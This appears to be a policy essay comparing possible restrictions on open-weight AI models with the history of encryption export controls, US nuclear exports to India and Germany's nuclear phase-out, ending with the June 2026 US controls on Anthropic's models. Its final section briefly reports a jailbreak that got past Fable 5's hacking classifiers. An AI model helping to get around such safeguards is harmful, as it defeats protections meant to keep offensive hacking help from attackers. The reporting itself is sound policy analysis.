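As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption method called Snuffle, which he wanted to publish and discuss with other researchers. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a defence article and that he needed a licence. Bernstein sued in 1995. The trial court held that source code, the text of a program as a programmer writes it, is speech under the First Amendment. It struck down the State Department's licensing rule in 1996 and the Commerce Department's version in 1997.

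In May 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote for the majority that the licence was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. American courts rarely allow such restraints. She found that the rule gave officials "boundless discretion" over scientific expression and lacked adequate safeguards. For instance, an application could wait indefinitely once it reached the president, and an applicant had no real way to challenge a refusal in court.

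Judge Cheryl Krause (2026) re-examined the decision in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a later case about files for printing guns, and found it more complicated than its reputation for establishing that code is speech. The majority in Bernstein's case relied on evidence that cryptographers use source code to state ideas precisely and check one another's work. It expressed no opinion on object code, the machine-readable version that a computer runs. The dissenting judge considered encryption source code a tool for building things. The decision never became binding, because the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion in September 1999. The government then changed its rules, and the rehearing never took place.

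Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for teaching. He challenged rules that required a licence to export such source code to almost all destinations (Fromer 2001, *Sixth Circuit Classifies Computer Source Code as Protected Speech*). The trial court ruled against him because it thought source code was not expressive enough to count as protected speech. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), comparing source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. But it did not decide whether the licensing rule was lawful. The government had just amended the rule, so the Sixth Circuit sent the case back for the trial court to examine the new version.

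That new version came from a policy the White House announced in September 1999 and Commerce put into force in January 2000. The policy no longer required key recovery and let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a single technical review, except to a few countries under embargo. Anyone could publish encryption source code online after emailing the government the web address.

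Pressure on the government had built up by then. Foreign companies were selling strong encryption products that American companies could not export. More than half the House of Representatives had co-sponsored the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, which would have made strong encryption a legal right. Slate's *The Lessons of the Crypto Wars* (2015) describes that support as equal to the overwhelming House vote in June 2015 against funding government-mandated back doors. The government had also lost in the Ninth Circuit four months before the announcement. By the end of the decade, according to New America's *OTI explores history of the crypto wars*, policymakers had endorsed strong encryption for the sake of the economy, internet security and civil liberties.

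A restriction can leave behind weakened software that nobody can recall. In 2015, years after the old encryption controls were repealed, researchers found that many web servers and browsers still accepted the weak "export-grade" keys of the 1990s, and that an attacker could trick them into using those keys.

### Attempts to bring restriction back

Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for makers of encryption products to give the government a way to read messages. Within about five weeks, his office said he had no plans for a bill. Before the end of October, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which considerably widened police and intelligence powers but did not restrict encryption.

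This is some evidence against the reversal argument, because the crisis was severe and a proposal to restrict encryption was available. The evidence is limited, though, because the hijackers had mostly used ordinary phones and email, and investigators found little sign that encryption had helped them, so supporters of a restriction could not point to a harm it would have prevented.

The San Bernardino attack of December 2015, in which a married couple killed 14 people in California, had a clearer connection to encryption. The FBI could not open an iPhone used by one of the attackers, Syed Farook. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove the phone's limit on passcode guesses. Apple refused, arguing that such a tool would endanger its other customers. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* suggests this may have been the first time people discussed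 encryption at the dinner table. A Pew Research Center poll that month found that 51% of Americans thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38% thought it should not. In March, however, the FBI got into the phone with outside help, and the Justice Department dropped the case before any higher court ruled on it.

In April 2016 Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, who led the Senate Intelligence Committee, published a draft law that would have required any company that received a court order to hand over the data in readable form or help the government read it. A company can't do this if only its customers hold the keys, so the draft would in effect have outlawed products designed that way. Technology companies and security experts objected, the White House did not support the draft, and the senators never formally introduced it. A similar bill, the Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act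 of June 2020, also failed. R Street's *What are the Crypto Wars?* (2021) concluded that the debate "never truly went away".

The next major incident pushed policy towards encryption. In late 2024 officials disclosed that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several large American phone companies. The hackers had collected some targets' calls and text messages and reportedly reached the systems the companies keep for court-ordered wiretaps. In December the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency advised people at high risk, such as senior officials, to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, in which only the sender and recipient hold the keys. FBI officials gave similar advice but still asked for "responsibly managed" encryption, meaning encryption that a company could open for a court.

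Two years later the government was worried that AI might break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the labs' progress had alarmed the NSA and that the administration had asked them to pause the work. A joint statement by OpenAI and Anthropic, published a day earlier (Anthropic, 2026), did not mention any such request. In it, the companies argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries, and said they had restricted access to their findings.

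### Why the restrictions stayed away

Official endorsement explains little of this. The controls ended only after companies, researchers and much of Congress had turned against them, so the endorsement was more a result of their victory than a cause of it. It also did not stop FBI directors under both parties from campaigning for access to encrypted data, and they suffered no obvious political damage for departing from the 1999 position. Even so, four later presidents kept the main provisions of the liberalisation, although it was an ordinary regulation that Commerce could have rewritten at any time.

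Commercial interests explain more, especially in the 1990s. Software companies were losing foreign sales, and online shops and banks needed customers to trust them with card numbers. These interests grew after 2000, partly because the new rule let companies put strong encryption into everything they sold. This is much like the policy feedback Pierson describes, but it came from a legal change that companies could rely on. The July 2025 endorsement of open models did not give companies a comparable legal basis.

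Business opposition alone was probably not enough to prevent restrictions on encryption software, because the government did impose requirements on phone companies. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 required them to make their networks easy to tap, though not to break encryption for which customers held the keys. Phone companies were few, and their equipment was inside the country. Encryption software was already abroad, and foreign programmers could write more of it, so controls on American companies could not keep it from a determined criminal or spy.

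The courts probably mattered least. Neither Bernstein nor Junger won a final appeal ruling that struck down the rules, and France, where the First Amendment does not apply, relaxed some of the strictest controls in western Europe in January 1999. The government's loss in the Ninth Circuit may have led the administration to relax the rules sooner, or to relax them more for people who publish source code. That loss cannot explain why Congress rejected later proposals, since the 2016 draft dealt with companies' products and court orders and did not require anyone to get permission to publish.

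The technical argument against back doors seems to have decided the later disputes. If a company can open its customers' messages for the police, a thief or a foreign government that breaks into the company may be able to open them too. This argument divided the government itself. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, opposed mandatory back doors in 2016, and the Salt Typhoon hacks later provided a concrete example of the risk. Opponents of restrictions also benefited because no incident had a visible death toll that the public could blame on encryption, so the case cannot show what would have happened after such a disaster. It does suggest that a general crisis is not enough to win a restriction unless its supporters can explain convincingly how it would have helped.

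### What the court cases settle about model weights

Anyone who wants to stop the US government from restricting open weights will probably cite Bernstein and Junger. The cases support Vagle's caution in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), which considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing regime include First Amendment protections anyway.

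Court rulings have settled fairly firmly that some code can be speech. Whether that helps a developer depends on how a court would treat weights, which programmers don't write or read as text. The most detailed guidance is Judge Krause's February 2026 opinion for the Third Circuit. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns with 3D printers, and New Jersey had made it a crime to send such files to unlicensed residents. The company argued that all code is speech. The court disagreed. It held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use, and that laws against spreading computer viruses are not automatically unconstitutional. Courts must look at the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code communicates. The company lost because its complaint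 did not include enough of these facts.

On most of these points, weights look more functional than source code. Most people download them only to run a model. But some researchers study and compare weights, so a laboratory that publishes its weights and methods for other scientists has a better claim to be communicating than a company that supplies weights only as a product.

Commentators disagree about whether the First Amendment protects model weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights work mainly as machine-readable instructions, while people use source code to express ideas to one another. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. By contrast, an article in Lawfare treats language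 models as models of expressive activity, with a claim to strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a government to pass. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* accepts that weights may have some First Amendment dimension but denies that this invalidates safety laws in general.

Even if weights are speech, a restriction on them could survive. In Junger's case the Sixth Circuit called for intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show that a rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not burden speech much more than necessary. The Second Circuit applied the same test in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) and upheld a law against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the program did. Lawyers usually cite three appeals for the idea that code is speech, and *Corley* is the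 only one in which the judges finally decided whether a restriction was lawful. A limit on models that can carry out dangerous cyberattacks would resemble the DVD law, but a limit on models because of their political slant would be much harder to defend.

If weights are speech, requiring a licence to publish them would be a prior restraint. The withdrawn Bernstein opinion suggests that such a requirement would need published criteria, a deadline for each decision, and quick court review to have a chance of surviving. Capability thresholds of the kind NTIA proposed in 2024 would help by limiting officials' discretion. A licensing scheme based on the Action Plan, which has no such thresholds, would give officials discretion close to what Fletcher criticised in Bernstein.

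None of these rulings binds the whole country. The Third Circuit covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Many of the largest American AI developers are in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. The withdrawal of the Bernstein opinion left the question open there. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code in general or only code with further signs of expressiveness. In September 2026 the Court told New Jersey to respond to the petition (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*).

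The first ruling on whether to suspend a restriction on weights could matter more than the final judgment, because lawsuits can last years. Defense Distributed and New Jersey have been in court since 2018. If a judge suspended the restriction for even a week while considering a challenge, a developer could publish a model in that week, and a later government win would come too late to restrict it. If the judge left the restriction in force, a developer with a good constitutional argument might wait years, by which time the model would be obsolete.

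### Where the analogy fails

Encryption mainly protects the people who use it. It can hide a criminal's messages from the police, but it doesn't help the criminal read anyone else's. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help someone repair a system or break into it. Installing repairs takes time, and an attacker needs only one unrepaired system. For this reason, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argues in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that giving everyone the same model at once is a bad outcome, and that defenders need a better model first.

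Restriction can also hurt defenders. When the administration restricted Anthropic's closed models in June 2026, more than a hundred security and technology executives complained that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. That objection is strongest for software, where the same model can find a flaw and help fix it. It is much weaker for biology, where a vaccine takes months at best.

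The case for encryption also grew stronger as more of daily life moved online and attacks on unprotected data became more common. Support for open models could grow or shrink, because the models keep changing. An open model that is harmless this year may have a dangerous successor, so the arguments that protected encryption for 25 years might protect open models only up to some level of ability.

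Restricting models might be easier than restricting encryption in one way. A single programmer could write PGP, and anyone with a textbook and enough skill could write something similar. Few organisations have the computing power to train a leading model, so a government has few developers to deal with before release. But controls on encryption failed largely because foreigners could make it for themselves, and several Chinese laboratories can already train and publish comparable open-weight models.

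## Nuclear technology: two reversals after an incident

Encryption never caused a disaster, so its history doesn't show what a government does when a technology it has promoted goes visibly wrong. Two nuclear cases come closer to showing this. In 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion with plutonium from an imported reactor, and the American government, which had promoted nuclear exports for twenty years, spent the next four years tightening controls on them. In 2010 Germany extended the lives of its reactors, but it began closing them a few months later, days after the Fukushima accident in Japan. Both governments changed course, but only the German government still controlled everything it wanted to restrict.

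### Eisenhower's offer

American nuclear policy began with secrecy. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress classified nearly everything about the technology and in effect banned its export. Officials understood the danger of sharing it, and a State Department report that year concluded that the peaceful and military development of atomic energy were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent".

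President Eisenhower changed direction in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He argued that other countries would eventually learn how to make nuclear weapons, and proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other fissionable material, which can fuel reactors or bombs, to a new international agency. The agency would distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity in "power-starved areas of the world". Eisenhower (1953), in *Atoms for Peace Speech*, presented the offer as reflecting the nation's character: "My country wants to be constructive, not destructive." He also thought it an advantage that the scheme could start without a complete system of world-wide inspection.

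Rivalry with the Soviet Union was a major reason for the offer. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*, US officials expected that Moscow would soon be able to help other countries with peaceful nuclear technology, and feared that it would win a propaganda victory in the developing world. About seventy years later, the White House reasoned similarly about China and open models.

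Congress then revised the Atomic Energy Act in August 1954 to let companies export nuclear technology and materials to countries that promised not to use them for weapons. The government opened a school for foreign scientists at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, declassified hundreds of studies, and signed cooperation agreements with more than two dozen countries. In late 1955, nearly two million Indians visited an American exhibit on nuclear energy at a trade fair in New Delhi. Between 1954 and 1974 India received more than $93 million in loans and grants, three-quarters of it for a power station at Tarapur, north of Bombay.

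This was a much stronger endorsement than the Action Plan's section on open models because a statute, public money and long contracts backed it. It also required every recipient to promise peaceful use, so an official who later wanted to cut off a country that broke its promise could cite the original policy. The Action Plan's open-model section has no such condition.

### Twenty years of warnings

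Isidor Rabi, a physicist who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee, told the State Department in September 1955 that without effective international controls even a country like India would start making weapons once it had plutonium. Reactors produce plutonium as they use uranium fuel. A country that can chemically separate the plutonium from the used fuel, a process called reprocessing, has material for bombs.

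Canada had already agreed to supply India with a suitable research reactor, later named CIRUS. It ran on natural uranium and sustained the reaction with heavy water, which is made with a heavier form of hydrogen. The United States agreed in 1956 to provide the heavy water, and India promised to use it only for research into, and the use of, atomic energy for peaceful purposes. Neither supplier insisted on strong inspections. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) describes the safeguards on the reactor as lax and those on the heavy water as weak.

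American help included training and design work as well as equipment. More than 1,100 Indian scientists trained at facilities in the United States between 1955 and 1974, according to the commentary site Foreign Policy In Focus, and an American firm won the contract to draw up blueprints for India's first reprocessing plant.

Governments had several more warnings once CIRUS was running. In 1968 Canadian officials discovered that India might be developing a nuclear device, and India insisted that peaceful purposes could include explosives. In 1970 the United States rejected this reading in writing to India. In 1972 Canada's nuclear regulator thought India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass off the loss as scrap. Neither country took back its equipment or stopped the programme. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, recalls that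 the writer Leonard Beaton called Atoms for Peace one of "the most inexplicable political fantasies in history" in the 1960s, but that such opinions became common only after India's test.

### From the test to the statute

India exploded its device on 18 May 1974 and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a State Department cable from the same day, said that if the plutonium had come from the CIRUS reactor, as officials assumed, India had broken its promise under Washington's interpretation but not under its own.

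| Response | Date | Time since the test |
|---|---|---|
| Canada suspends nuclear cooperation with India | 22 May 1974 | 4 days |
| Supplier countries begin meeting | 1975 | about 1 year |
| President Ford turns against reprocessing | 28 October 1976 | 2 years 5 months |
| President Carter defers commercial reprocessing | 7 April 1977 | 2 years 11 months |
| Suppliers publish export guidelines | 11 January 1978 | 3 years 8 months |
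| Carter signs the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act | 10 March 1978 | 3 years 10 months |
| Last grace period in the Act ends | 10 March 1980 | 5 years 10 months |

Congress legislated a little under four years after the explosion, but more than 22 years after Rabi's warning. The explosion clearly mattered, since experts had described the danger for two decades without getting a law like this one.

The supplier countries, which became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, were the United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union. They met in London because one country's refusal to sell was useless if another would take the order. France had agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, and West Germany had agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil the equipment for almost the entire fuel cycle. Under American pressure South Korea dropped its purchase in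 1976, and France withdrew from the Pakistani deal in 1978. By then Pakistan had a route to a bomb that needed no plutonium, because the engineer A. Q. Khan had left the Netherlands at the end of 1975 with designs for centrifuges, machines that can enrich uranium to bomb grade.

Reprocessing at home was harder to give up, because American companies and laboratories had planned on it for years. Five days before he lost the 1976 election, Ford announced that the country should stop treating it as a necessary step. Carter went further and deferred it indefinitely. Two large projects stood in the way. Private investors had nearly finished a reprocessing plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, and the government was planning a reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, that would make more plutonium than it used. Carter (1978), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 Statement on Signing H.R. 8638 Into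 Law*, still called commitments to such projects "premature and unnecessary" a year after his decision. Congress kept paying for Clinch River until 1983. President Reagan lifted the ban on reprocessing in 1981, but no company took up reprocessing, because fresh uranium was cheaper. The industry's plans thus outlasted Carter's presidency with support from Congress, and ended because of poor economics.

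Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, a country without recognised nuclear weapons could buy American nuclear material or equipment only if it accepted International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections of all its peaceful nuclear activities, not just of the items it had bought. The president also had to stop nuclear exports to any such country that set off a nuclear device, unless he found that stopping them would seriously harm American aims. Congress applied that rule only to explosions after the Act took effect, so India's 1974 test did not trigger it.

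The Act only partly reversed the earlier policy. Congress promised a reliable fuel supply to countries that accepted the new conditions, and American companies continued to export reactors. The controls on technical information covered only what was "not available to the public". Congress could hardly have restricted the rest, because the government had spent twenty years publishing it. The effect was similar to that of the exemption for published weights in the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule.

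### The fight over fuel for Tarapur

The Act first conflicted with a 1963 cooperation agreement, in which the United States had promised to supply all the fuel for Tarapur and India had promised to use no other fuel there. India would not open all its facilities to inspectors, so the Act pointed towards ending the shipments, but the agreement required them to continue.

That agreement had softened the American response even before the Act. A government paper written after the test, now in the files of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recommended postponing the question of heavy water in CIRUS to avoid complicating talks about Tarapur. In 1978 Carter used an executive order to send 7,638 kilograms of uranium that the commission had not agreed to license.

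The larger dispute concerned two applications filed in September 1978 and August 1979. Congress had given existing customers a grace period. The inspection condition covered applications filed more than 18 months after the Act, and earlier ones if the first shipment would come at least 24 months after it. The State Department argued that both applications qualified for the grace period because they were filed before the September 1979 deadline and the first shipments should reasonably have left by March 1980. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980) disagreed. In May 1980 it decided by a formal vote of 4–0 that it could not issue the licences. A fifth commissioner was absent but supported the decision.

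Carter overruled the commission on 19 June and authorised the export of 39,718 kilograms of fuel. In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, Carter (1980) argued that if the United States stopped supplying fuel, India could say that Washington had broken the agreement and feel free to reprocess the used fuel it already had. Continued supply would keep American controls on that fuel in place. He also wanted good relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Neither reason involved lobbying by exporters.

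Congress could stop the shipment only if both houses passed a resolution against it. The House did so by 299 votes to 98, according to the vote record *Sale of Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980) from the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group. In September the Senate rejected the resolution by 48 votes to 46, which allowed the shipment to go ahead.

Two years after signing the restriction, the president became the main obstacle to applying it. His motive matters to the lock-in argument because it depended on what the United States had already exported. India held used fuel containing plutonium and could misuse it, which gave India leverage over the United States. Users of a published model would not have the same leverage, because the publisher usually has no control left to lose over how the model is used. Companies with long contracts to run or maintain open models for a government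 might have a little leverage.

American nuclear exports to India ended after 1980, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2011). Tarapur kept running because France supplied it on the terms of the American agreement until 1995, when France also began to require full inspections. China and then Russia took over as suppliers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not adopt the full-inspection condition until 1992, eighteen years after India's test.

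The restriction was hard to sustain once businesses bore some of its cost. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, which triggered economic sanctions under American law. Pakistan was about to invite bids for $40 million worth of wheat, and farm interests complained that the sanctions would price them out. By 14 July Congress had exempted agriculture. Weiss, in *U.S.-India Nuclear Cooperation*, thinks India had expected the United States not to keep its sanctions for long. The nuclear embargo lasted longer, but President Bush promised in July 2005 to seek its end, and in 2008 Congress and the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed, although India had not given up its weapons or opened all its facilities to inspection.

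### Whether Atoms for Peace sped up the spread of weapons

The slow response matters less if the exports did little to spread nuclear weapons. In *Atoms for Peace*, Weiss (2003) is confident that they accelerated the spread. Henry Sokolski, a critic of the programme, thinks fewer countries would have got the bomb without it, and those that did would have got it much later.

Others credit the programme for the controls that came with it. The Arms Control Association's account accepts that Israel, India and Pakistan diverted American help to military uses, but points out that the IAEA, the inspection system and the general expectation that countries should not build nuclear weapons all grew out of Eisenhower's policy. These helped to detect and stop military projects in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea. An article in the IAEA Bulletin (2003) similarly concludes that Atoms for Peace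 sped up the spread of nuclear knowledge, but that secrecy would not have stopped it and would probably not have produced the rules.

The history of India's own reactors supports part of this defence. Inspectors monitored the fuel at Tarapur, while the plutonium for the 1974 device came from CIRUS, where India had given little more than a promise. This evidence covers only one country and two reactors, and India may have found CIRUS more convenient. But it fits the claim that the conditions attached to exports mattered more than the decision to export.

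Statistical studies disagree about whether nuclear assistance encourages weapons programmes. Matthew Fuhrmann found that even routine nuclear cooperation made countries more likely to pursue weapons. Matthew Kroenig blamed only the most sensitive help, such as reprocessing technology. Philipp Bleek found no support for either claim, and in some of his models countries that received civil help were less likely to get the bomb. Bleek suspected that a factor missing from his models explained this result. Hymans takes the result more seriously, arguing that foreign training gives scientists contacts and job offers abroad, which makes them harder for their government to control. Yugoslavia received generous help from both sides in the Cold War when controls were minimal. Many of its scientists left or argued with the regime, and its nuclear programme collapsed.

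Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, compared countries with and without nuclear electricity programmes. Those with programmes were not significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons, or to succeed if they did. He agrees that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but thinks two political effects offset this. A country that buys reactors attracts foreign intelligence agencies and inspectors, and sanctions hurt it more. He credits these effects largely to officials who acted on their fear of the spread of reactors. His study concerns power stations, so it does not fully cover the research reactors and training that Atoms for Peace also supplied, and CIRUS was a research reactor.

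These defences apply poorly to open-weight models, even if they are right about reactors. Inspectors can visit a reactor and count its fuel, and a supplier can threaten to stop the next delivery. A developer cannot monitor how published weights are used or cut off access to them, but it can do both with a closed model that it offers to foreign customers. Eisenhower's policy may therefore be a better precedent for promoting American closed models abroad than for publishing weights.

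### Germany after Fukushima

Germany had decided to give up nuclear power before endorsing it again. In 2002 a government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a phase-out law that let each reactor generate a fixed amount of electricity, equivalent to about 32 years of operation, before it had to close. Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats reversed this in the autumn of 2010. Calling nuclear power a bridge to renewable energy, the coalition extended the lives of the seven oldest reactors by eight years and those of the other ten by fourteen. The extension became law on 14 December 2010.

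An earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011. On 14 March, three months after the extension took effect, Merkel suspended it for three months. The next day she announced that the seven oldest reactors would shut down for that period. On 30 June the Bundestag voted by 513 to 79 for a new phase-out. Most of the members who had voted for the extension eight months earlier supported it. The law came into force on 6 August, 148 days after the tsunami. It immediately closed the seven oldest reactors and an eighth that was already out of service, and set closing dates for the other nine, the last at the end of 2022.

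No German reactor had failed. In May 2011 the government's Reactor Safety Commission reported that German plants were better protected against floods and power cuts than Fukushima had been. Politics had changed faster than the evidence about risk. In a state election on 27 March, the Greens won enough seats to lead the government of Baden-Württemberg, which conservatives had led for more than half a century.

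Fukushima alone did not produce this result, since other countries reacted differently to the same accident. Britain kept its plans for new reactors, and American regulators approved two in Georgia in February 2012. Germany had an anti-nuclear movement dating from the 1970s, a party in parliament that had grown out of it, and a 2002 phase-out law that it had abandoned only months before the accident. Merkel could therefore return to an old policy rather than invent one in a crisis, and the new final date was close to the one the 2002 law would have produced.

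The reactors' owners had money at stake but could not prevent the closures, though they did receive compensation. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that parliament could withdraw the extension without compensating companies for the extra years. However, companies were owed something for investments they had made in reliance on the extension between October 2010 and March 2011, and RWE and Vattenfall were owed something for electricity they had been entitled to generate under the 2002 law and now could not. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.43 billion, more than half of it to Vattenfall. Well under a tenth of the total was for investments made because of the extension. Most of the compensation therefore came from an older legal entitlement, and the brief endorsement of 2010 added little to the cost of reversing it.

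The speed of the shutdown also caused legal problems. In 2013, a court in Hesse ruled that the state had acted unlawfully when it ordered RWE to shut its two reactors at Biblis during the moratorium, partly because officials had not given the company a proper hearing. By then, the new law had already closed the reactors permanently.

The restriction lasted longer than the endorsement. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the loss of Russian gas gave Germany a strong reason to keep its last three reactors, and the government let them run three and a half months past the deadline, until 15 April 2023. Their owners had planned the closures for years and had neither the fuel nor the staffing plans to keep them running longer.

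### What each government could take back

In March 2011 the German authorities knew the address, owner and operator of every reactor in the country, and could order any of them to shut down that week. They could not remove the radioactive waste, for which Germany still has no permanent storage site, but nobody could build a new reactor without their knowledge.

The American government's prospects in 1978 were more mixed. It could stop deliveries of fuel and spare parts, as it eventually did, and exported uranium could sometimes be recovered. Atoms for Peace had sent research reactors abroad with fuel enriched enough for a bomb, and governments have since converted many of them to safer fuel and shipped the dangerous material home. *Nonproliferation Lessons Learned*, a speech published by New Paradigms Forum, lists this among the successes of the non-proliferation system. The work took decades,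 and it was possible because uranium is a physical substance that officials can count and that can't be copied.

Training and published research could not be taken back. Canadian officials cut off help within days of the test, but the CIRUS reactor stayed in India, outside their control, and ran until 2010. Their quick reaction achieved little there because the decision that mattered, to export the reactor without firm inspections, was almost twenty years old.

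Published weights can be copied as freely as published research, and they are easier to use. Hymans stresses that blueprints and equipment often fail to give a country real ability, because engineers also need know-how that comes only from practice. Lack of this know-how slowed many nuclear programmes, but a downloaded model works on the first day for anyone with suitable computers. Some know-how would still matter for biological attacks, since an attacker with good instructions must also succeed in a laboratory, but much less would matter for hacking, where the model can do the work itself.

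A government that published or permitted a dangerous model would also have far less time to respond than nuclear suppliers had. CIRUS started up in 1960 and India's test came fourteen years later, so suppliers had a long time to notice what was happening and demand better terms, but they only sent diplomatic notes.

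## The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's closed models

The American government acted much faster in June 2026, when it restricted two AI models three days after their release because of a private report about a security weakness. Both were closed models from the American company Anthropic, so the Action Plan's endorsement of open weights did not cover them. But the administration had also promised AI developers freedom from heavy regulation and had set out to sell American AI around the world, and neither position stopped it from restricting the models once officials saw a danger.

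### From deregulation to the June order

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A few weeks later, at a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance argued that countries would win the future by building AI and dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, the same White House took about fifteen months to start preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models.

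The change followed the arrival of Claude Mythos. Anthropic first shared the model in April 2026 with a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that it was too good at finding software security flaws to distribute more widely (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). According to Axios, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched its abilities. By early May, White House officials were considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models before release. The Commerce Department had also signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

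According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), Trump was about to sign such an order in late May, and the White House had already invited leading AI executives. He called off the signing on 21 May, worried that the order might weaken America's lead. The draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before the developer shared it with other partners, though some in the industry wanted 14 days.

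Accounts differ on how strict the draft was. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the draft's 90-day review as mandatory. That is probably wrong, because Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) found the signed text nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, found two notable differences between the versions. The signed order cut the 90 days to 30 and added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies in charge must consult.

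Trump signed the order on 2 June. Published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether each model meets that threshold. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners.

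This was a capability threshold, which the Action Plan's open-model section had lacked ten months earlier. The threshold covered only hacking and was secret, so a developer could not tell from public documents whether a new model would cross it. The testing framework that agencies produced in August under the order exempted open models.

Trump also wrote into the order that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing or releasing a model. This prevents agencies from using that section as their legal basis for such a requirement, but it does not rule out licences under other laws. A later clause preserves the authority Congress has already given each department. The Commerce Department already had broad authority over exports, which it used ten days later.

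### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the version for the general public, has much stronger safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each conversation, and when they detect a possible request for help with hacking, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend computer systems.

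Researchers at Amazon then reported a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

The letter barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a Commerce Department licence. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg account in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. He did state the legal ground, which was that officials feared military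 intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so that evening it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

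Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It understood the jailbreak to be essentially a request that Fable 5 read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and the flaws Fable 5 found were minor and already known. It also warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases, since no developer can yet make a model that nobody can trick. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it uses a fair process set out in law.

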